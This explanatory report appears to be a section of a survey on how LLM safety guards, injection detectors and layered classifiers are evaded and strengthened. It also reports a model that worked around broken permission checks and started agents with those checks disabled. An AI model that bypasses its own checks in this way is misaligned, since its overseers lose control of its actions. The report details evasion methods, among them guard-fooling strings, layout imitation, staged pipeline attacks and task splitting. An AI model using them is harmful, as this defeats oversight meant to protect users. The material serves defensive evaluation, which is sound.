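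Fixed attacks can also make a detector look effective when the model itself resists the attack. The standard template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, so it would have had a 0% success rate with any detector. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time without a detector and between 49% and 81% with one.

Many of the successful injections contained nothing that looked like an attack. One presented deleting a file as a routine step required by company policy. A detector that receives only this text cannot determine that the user never asked for the deletion, and flagging every such instruction would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

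Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

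### Getting a string into the main model's answer

Emojis are not the only thing an attacker can lead the main model to put in its own answer. Mangaokar and colleagues showed in 2024 that the same route can defeat an output guard completely if two conditions hold. The first is that some string $\Delta$ makes the guard answer "safe" whatever text follows it. The second is that an addition $a$ to the prompt can make the main model begin its answer with that string and then answer as it otherwise would. With $M$ for the main model, $g$ for the guard's score and $\tau$ for its threshold, the conditions are

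$$
g(\Delta\cdot r)<\tau \ \text{ for every answer } r,
\qquad
M(a\cdot x)=\Delta\cdot M(x)\ \text{ for every prompt } x,
$$

where the dot joins two texts. If both hold, then

$$
g\big(M(a\cdot x)\big)=g\big(\Delta\cdot M(x)\big)<\tau .
$$

The guard therefore passes the answer to any prompt, however harmful. The attacker still needs a jailbreak that works on the main model, because the string affects only the guard.

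Both conditions hold only approximately in practice, and lengthening the string helps with one but hurts the other. A longer string gives the attacker more text with which to influence the guard, and in the experiments longer strings generally fooled it more often. But the main model has to reproduce the string, and each extra token is another chance for a mistake. If a model copied each token correctly 99% of the time, it would reproduce a 20-token string perfectly 82% of the time and an 80-token string only 45% of the time. Mangaokar and colleagues therefore chose an intermediate length.

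Their results are mainly of historical interest, since most of the guards were general chat models of the time given a short safety question. In one test, a GPT-3.5 guard protected Llama 2 70B. An existing jailbreak that rewrites requests to be more persuasive had succeeded 66% of the time without a guard and 0% with it. With the PRP additions, it succeeded 80% of the time despite the guard. This is higher than the rate without a guard, probably because the additions also made the main model more likely to comply. The attackers had no access to the guard and had developed their string on other, open models, so strings can evidently transfer between guards, just as word rankings from an open detector helped against Azure Prompt Shield.

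Of the three guards, GPT-3.5 was the best at stopping the original jailbreak, which succeeded against it at most 12% of the time across three main models. Against PRP, it was slightly weaker than the other two, with attacks succeeding 80% to 88% of the time, compared with 74% to 80%. When the first Llama Guard protected Mistral 7B, a model that answered nearly every harmful request on its own, PRP raised the success rate from 48% to 91% for attackers who had the guard's weights and to 93% for attackers who saw only its output probabilities.

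These figures are based on a loose definition of success. An answer counted as harmful if the guard passed it and it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, such as "I cannot". Gibberish or a harmless reply to a misunderstood request could therefore count as a success.

An input guard could block PRP's prompts, since each prompt has to contain or otherwise specify the unusual string. PRP's experiments did not test this, because their guards read only the answer. But another string might make the input guard answer "safe", and researchers have since attacked input and output guards together. PRP also suggests testing separately whether any string makes the output guard pass many different harmful answers and how reliably the main model copies text on request. Newer models probably copy text better than those of 2024, which would make longer strings more practical for attackers.

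### Guards that judge the wrong passage

An attacker can also mislead a guard built on a language model with text that imitates the layout of the guard's prompt. The guard receives its instructions and the untrusted text as one stream of tokens, and has to rely on the layout to identify which part to judge.

Kanwat tested an attack on Mistral's Shieldstral, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard. The attacker leaves the harmful request intact and adds a harmless passage, presented as the text to be judged. In the main test, this got all 75 harmful requests past Shieldstral, which had flagged every one of them without the addition. A plain instruction to disregard the request got none of them through, so the guard was apparently classifying the wrong passage rather than following the attacker's instructions.

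If so, the verdict should depend on the added passage. In a smaller test on 39 requests, a harmless passage got every request through, a borderline one got a third through, and a harmful one got none through. On four of the five guards, the attack succeeded at most 14% of the time when the added passage was harmful. On the fifth, ShieldGemma, one form of the attack succeeded about 84% of the time whether the passage was harmful or not, which looks more like general confusion than a mix-up between passages. Adding any harmless text after the request was also enough to get past Llama Guard 3 in 41% of cases.

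For each guard, the strongest version of the attack succeeded on 93% to 100% of the requests that the guard normally flagged, but Kanwat picked that version from 52 after seeing the results. A version chosen beforehand succeeded on 72% to 100%. The guards at the low end include gpt-oss-safeguard, which receives its policy in a separate system message that the untrusted text cannot enter.

Some developers avoid this problem by using classifiers that only produce a label. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuardNet* that such classifiers are less exposed to instructions hidden in the text because they do not generate text. That seems reasonable, but such classifiers can still be defeated by an attacker who searches for weaknesses. At least three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues defeated were classifiers of this general kind.

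### A repair, and the search that beat it

Kanwat then trained Shieldstral to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. If $g_0$ is the score from the original guard, the training target for a text $c$ with parts $s$ is

$$
t(c)=\max\Big\{g_0(c),\ \max_{s} g_0(s)\Big\}.
$$

Adding a harmless passage cannot lower this target. Training the guard to ignore the added passage would be simpler, but an attacker could then put the harmful text there. When Kanwat trained a guard this way, it flagged only 0.8% of texts with harm in the added passage, while the guard trained on the maximum flagged at least 95%.

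The attacker's success rate fell from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6% across two training runs, when tested on types of attack held out of training and new harmless passages. Kanwat then had a program search for weaknesses in the guard from the first run, using the guard's scores and up to 300 queries per request. The program found a successful attack for 47 of the 50 requests.

| Test on Shieldstral | Before training | After training |
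|---|---|---|
| Success of attack types used in training | 87.9% | 1.0–1.8% |
| Success of held-out attack types | 75.0% | 0.8–1.6% |
| Success of a search using the guard's scores | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Ordinary harmless texts flagged | 5.9% | 5.2–5.3% |
| Harmless texts flagged when they carry a harmless added passage | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The search usually succeeded by putting the added text in a position that was rare in the training examples. The held-out tests missed this gap because they never varied the position. On 26 of the 47 requests, the search could also succeed with ordinary harmless text that did not imitate the guard's layout. The training had mostly fixed the guard's weakness to imitations of its layout, but left a more general weakness to added text.

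A second search tried 684 attacks on each request without using the scores to choose them, and beat the trained guard on only 4 of the 50 requests. This doesn't show that hiding the scores would protect the guard, because the two searches also used different harmless passages, and every successful attack in the first search used a passage that the second did not have.

On another guard, Llama Guard 3, the repair cut the success rate of held-out attacks from 82% to 2.5%, but the false positive rate on harmless texts with a harmless added passage rose from 2.4% to 22.5%.

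Nasr and colleagues note that training image-recognition models on a fixed set of attacks failed in much the same way, and that developers got meaningful robustness only by optimising new attacks throughout training. *WARD* (2026) applies a similar approach to web agents. Its guard kept near-perfect detection when malicious pages also contained text aimed at the guard, while existing guards missed many more of these pages. That result is less convincing because the developers apparently used the same attack generator in training and in one of their tests, but they also report strong results against adaptive attacks from a separate framework.

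### What to report

A single average of Shieldstral's results would hide the difference between 1% and 94%, so testers should report fixed, held-out and adaptive attacks separately. A fixed list is easy to rerun and helps check whether an update has made a guard worse. A held-out test should leave out whole types of attack, including their position and language. Kanwat also tried a filter that looked for text imitating the guard's layout. It stopped every type of attack used in training but missed 23% of the held-out attacks, all from two types that used Spanish or Chinese labels.

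A report of an adaptive test needs to state what the attacker could see, how many queries the attacker could make, and how many requests the test covered. If the tester runs several attacks, a request should count as a failure of the guard when any of them succeeds. Against the trained Shieldstral, the score-based search alone succeeded on 47 of 50 requests, and adding the other attacks raised the total to 49.

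Each attack result also needs a false-positive rate measured at the same threshold, since a guard that flags everything would pass all three tests. The harmless test set needs to include forms, chat logs and similar documents as well as ordinary messages, because Kanwat's filter, combined with the guard, flagged 59% of harmless texts laid out in these ways. For an agent, it is also useful to report the share of ordinary tasks it still completes.

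A failed adaptive attack shows only that the guard withstood that attack with that budget. A stronger attack halved LADE's detection rate, and people succeeded in scenarios where the automated search had failed. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers also try to break their own defences by hand, since they are often best placed to know where the weak points are.

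## Building a layered defence when each guard can be evaded

Suppose an application runs two guards on every prompt and blocks the prompt if either guard flags it. Each guard misses 10% of harmful prompts. If their failures are independent, the pair misses 10% of 10%, or 1%. If both fail on the same prompts, the pair still misses 10% and the second guard adds only cost. With $m$ for each guard's miss rate and $\rho$ for the correlation between their misses, the pair misses

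$$
m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).
$$

If two guards each miss 10% of harmful prompts, both will miss the same prompt 1% of the time if their misses are independent, and 5.5% of the time if the correlation between their misses is 0.5. A tester can measure this overlap by running both guards on the same harmful prompts and counting those that both miss. The test should include altered prompts, because guards that fail on different ordinary prompts may still fail together under attack. For example, emoji smuggling evaded all six detectors that Hackett and colleagues tested. An adaptive attacker also looks for prompts that both guards miss, so the 1% figure is close to a best case.

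The false alarm rate depends on how the application combines the guards' verdicts. The assumptions in this table are that each guard flags 3% of harmless prompts and that all errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One guard alone | 10% | 3% |
| Block if either guard flags | 1% | 5.9% |
| Block only if both guards flag | 19% | 0.09% |

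An attacker can improve the odds of success by retrying. If an attack works with probability $p$ on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has about an 87% chance of working at least once in 200 tries.

Results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 model show that real attempts are not independent. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts to hijack the model in each of 40 coding scenarios. With prompt-injection detectors running, 2.05% of attempts succeeded. Independent attempts at that rate would have produced at least one success in about 39 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 18, so some scenarios were much easier to attack than others.

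A stronger version of the attacker succeeded on 56.87% of attempts without the detectors and 12.80% with them. But the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40, so the detectors gave little protection against someone with 200 tries. Gray Swan had trained both versions of the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, so the test was harsher than what most real attackers could manage.

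### An attack on the whole pipeline

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) tested layered guards against an attacker who had prepared for them. It placed an input guard and an output guard around Qwen3-14B, an open model. Both guards were a general-purpose Gemma 2 model prompted with a few examples, which did better overall than the dedicated open guards in the study. A standard attack that rephrases requests persuasively succeeded on 0% of ClearHarm, a set of plainly dangerous requests. A staged attack that targeted the components one at a time succeeded on 71%, and a version of it developed on a different pipeline succeeded on 33%.

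The thresholds favoured the defender, since the pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, far more than most applications could accept. Other conditions favoured the attacker. A request counted as a success if any of 40 rephrasings worked, and the 71% comes from the best of four versions of the attack. The attacker could also see which component had blocked each request. The 33% result is meant to represent an attacker without that information. However, to save time, the researchers chose the attack partly by checking candidates against the target's individual guards, so a real outsider might do worse.

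McKenzie and colleagues still conclude that layers help. The pipeline stopped the standard attack completely, and even the best staged attack was less successful against the pipeline than the standard attack was against the unguarded model. Getting past the guards made it harder to get a useful answer from the model.

The main advice is to hide which layer blocked a request. Refusals should look the same whether they come from a guard or the main model, and the system should run every check even after an early one flags the request, so that response times don't reveal which check flagged it. The extra checks use compute without changing the outcome, and identical refusals don't tell wrongly blocked users why they were blocked.

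They also advise developers to make their guards different from public models, for example by training them on private data. They advise against releasing models closely related to those guards or offering them as a separate moderation service. A business that installs Llama Guard unchanged can't follow this advice. It could train the guard further on its own examples, but it would have to collect them and repeat its tests after each change.

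### Checking an answer together with its prompt

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, combined an input guard with an output guard that read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this system. One scattered pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, so the input guard did not flag it. The other led the model to disguise its answer, sometimes in innocent-sounding terms whose real meaning was clear only from the prompt, which the output guard could not see.

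Such disguises also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that combined scattered requests with disguised answers, and to 49% under another. An attacker who needs accurate technical instructions would get worse ones. But the gap suggests that some disguises reduce accuracy much less than others, and attackers can look for those.

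Anthropic's replacement was an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the main model writes it, with the prompt still in context. McKenzie and colleagues deliberately avoided this design because text in the prompt that fools an input guard might also fool the output check. Their worry is reasonable, because Kanwat easily got several guards to judge the wrong passage.

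The exchange classifier did better in Anthropic's own tests. In a bounty programme, participants looked for a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious flaw when an attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants found 13 such flaws in 695,000 queries to the older system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier.

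That is roughly half the rate, but the numbers are small. If the two systems had been equally weak, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 flaws about a quarter of the time by chance. The systems also protected different models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little. Attack times also favour the exchange classifier. Participants found four attacks on the older system that got answers to all eight questions, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

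The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing power than the older pair, because a larger model now had to read the answers as well as the prompts.

### Cascades and probes

To reduce that cost, Anthropic built a cascade. As in OpenAI's two-stage system, a small classifier selects which exchanges go to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't block the user, so developers can set a low threshold there. In Anthropic's cascade, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. The whole system cost less than a fifth as much to run as the single exchange classifier, although a newer second-stage classifier alone would have cut the cost to a third.

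A cascade saves money but doesn't give the protection of two independent layers. It blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it, so an attacker needs to evade only one of them. The first stage therefore has to miss almost nothing.

In 569,000 queries, bounty participants found five serious flaws in the cascade but no attack that drew detailed enough answers to all eight questions. However, according to a footnote, expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across most questions in a field), with substantial effort and automated tools. Failing to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty is therefore weak evidence that attackers with more skill or better tools would also fail.

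Anthropic's final system uses a linear probe, like those that Fomin trained, as its first stage. The probe reads the main model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. For each token $t$, the probe calculates

$$
p_t=\sigma(w^{\top}h_t+b),
$$

where $h_t$ is the list of activations at that token, $w$ and $b$ are values learned in training, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability of harm. The main model has already computed $h_t$, so the probe adds almost no cost. One odd token can produce a misleadingly high score, so the developers average scores over 16 tokens during training and use a running average in operation.

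If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%.

A probe may also be less likely than a second ordinary guard to repeat the first guard's errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights for each pair on the test data itself, which inflates the results, but equal weights for the probe and classifier worked nearly as well.

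Like Lee and colleagues' LADE, a probe relies on the main model itself, which may make it harder to evade than a separate guard. However, McKenzie and colleagues cite earlier work that got past activation monitors. Anthropic's probes also flagged more harmless scientific requests than its separate classifiers did, and a business that rents a model usually can't read the activations a probe needs.

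Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious flaw, which did not apply to all eight questions. The table compares the four systems, with compute measured relative to the separate guards.

| System | Serious flaws | Queries | Flaws per 100,000 queries | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100% | 0.073% |
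| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

There is much stronger evidence that the final system uses less compute than that it has fewer flaws, since finding one more flaw would have doubled its flaw rate. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. The 0.05% figure includes correct refusals, so it isn't a false-positive rate.

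### Newer classifiers and the cost of a wide margin

Anthropic later used the same general design against cyberattacks. Soon after it released Claude Fable 5 in June, Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

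Some of those false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic sets the threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only low-risk material. The low threshold also blocks some legitimate programming work. By September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but still more than its Opus 5 model.

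The way a system handles blocked requests can also affect other layers. On most interfaces, requests that Fable 5.1's cyber classifier flags go to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with Gray Swan's stronger attacker and no injection detectors, every successful hijack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. This doesn't prove that the switch caused the failures, because the requests that trigger the classifier may be more dangerous. On a separate benchmark of fixed attacks, attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate on both routes. Still, an attacker who can trigger the classifier may be able to choose which model reads an injection, so testers need to attack the fallback model too.

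### Limits on attempts and monitoring across requests

A guard that judges one exchange at a time can miss a task spread over several. Testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 without getting a working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, however, they obtained one by splitting the work into requests that looked harmless or educational and using a weaker model for the most dangerous steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own. Monitoring an account might reveal that a task is being split up, but it would not show the work done on another company's model.

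Monitoring can also catch attackers while they are still searching for an attack that works. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports an automated attack that beat classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI but triggered many flags during its development. The paper therefore recommends monitoring across requests.

Operators can lower an attacker's chance of success by limiting flagged attempts. If an attack works on 1% of independent tries and the operator suspends an account after ten flags, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding before suspension. With 20 accounts, the attacker gets 200 tries and an 87% chance. The limit therefore works only if new accounts are hard to get or the operator can link accounts held by the same attacker, and both usually require collecting more information about ordinary users.

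Automatic suspension also requires a low false-positive rate. A harmless user who sends 2,000 messages would receive about 60 flags from a guard that flags 3% of harmless text, but about one from a guard that flags 0.05%. Some harmless users would be flagged more often than average, since a biology student or security engineer may trigger the same false alarm every day. Human review before suspension would help, but it takes staff time and exposes private conversations to the reviewers.

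Neither measure does much against an attack that someone has perfected elsewhere. The transferred version of the staged attack in *STACK* needed only 40 queries to the target per request. Per-account limits are also a poor defence against prompt injection, because an attacker can send the same email to a thousand people whose agents each read it once. An operator has to compare flagged material across users to notice this. In a risk report, Anthropic lists offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty and rapid response alongside its real-time classifiers.

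### False alarms that an attacker provokes

Attackers can also make a guard flag harmless content from ordinary users. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small changes to harmless photographs that caused image guards to flag them. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged none of the originals, but it flagged up to 84% of the altered images when they were paired with realistic user requests. Someone could post such images online and wait for other people to upload them to a service that uses the guard. In a test with smaller alterations, compressing or blurring the images only reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to between 61% and 71%.

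The attack needed the guard's weights, and images made for one guard fooled another less than 4% of the time. The study did not test text. An attacker might not need optimisation against a text guard, since a web page that openly contains alarming material could be enough to stop an agent from summarising it.

Some defences make this attack more damaging. If either of two guards can block a request, an attacker needs to trigger only one of them. If flags count towards suspension, the victims may lose their accounts. An operator could still block a request when one guard flags it, but count the flag against the user only if a different guard agrees. The low transfer rate between image guards suggests that this would protect most victims from suspension, though every flagged request would need a second check and the operator would act more slowly against real attackers. An attacker with both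 guards' weights might still be able to fool both.

### Permissions that hold when detection fails

Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage when every guard misses an attack. If an agent that summarises email cannot send it, an injected instruction to forward private messages will fail even if no guard recognises it. Anthropic warns that any agent is exposed if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. Developers can separate those abilities where the task allows it, or require a person's approval for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. These restrictions make the agent less useful, and people asked to approve too many actions may stop reading the requests.

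Auto mode, the default permission setting in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, requires less human attention. It combines detectors that check incoming material for injections with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. In a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in ten scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. But the attacks were originally developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not adapt to auto mode. The action check is also a classifier, so an attacker may be able to evade it.

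Permissions hold more reliably when something outside the agent enforces them. A read-only database account, for example, will reject a deletion whatever instructions the agent has received. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught rare cases in which its new model worked around broken permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started other agents with the checks turned off. These and similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task, not to cause harm. An injected instruction could lead an agent to bypass checks in the same way. Restricted accounts prevent this only if someone sets them up and maintains them for each kind of task, and the agent will sometimes fail at legitimate work because it lacks a permission nobody expected it to need.
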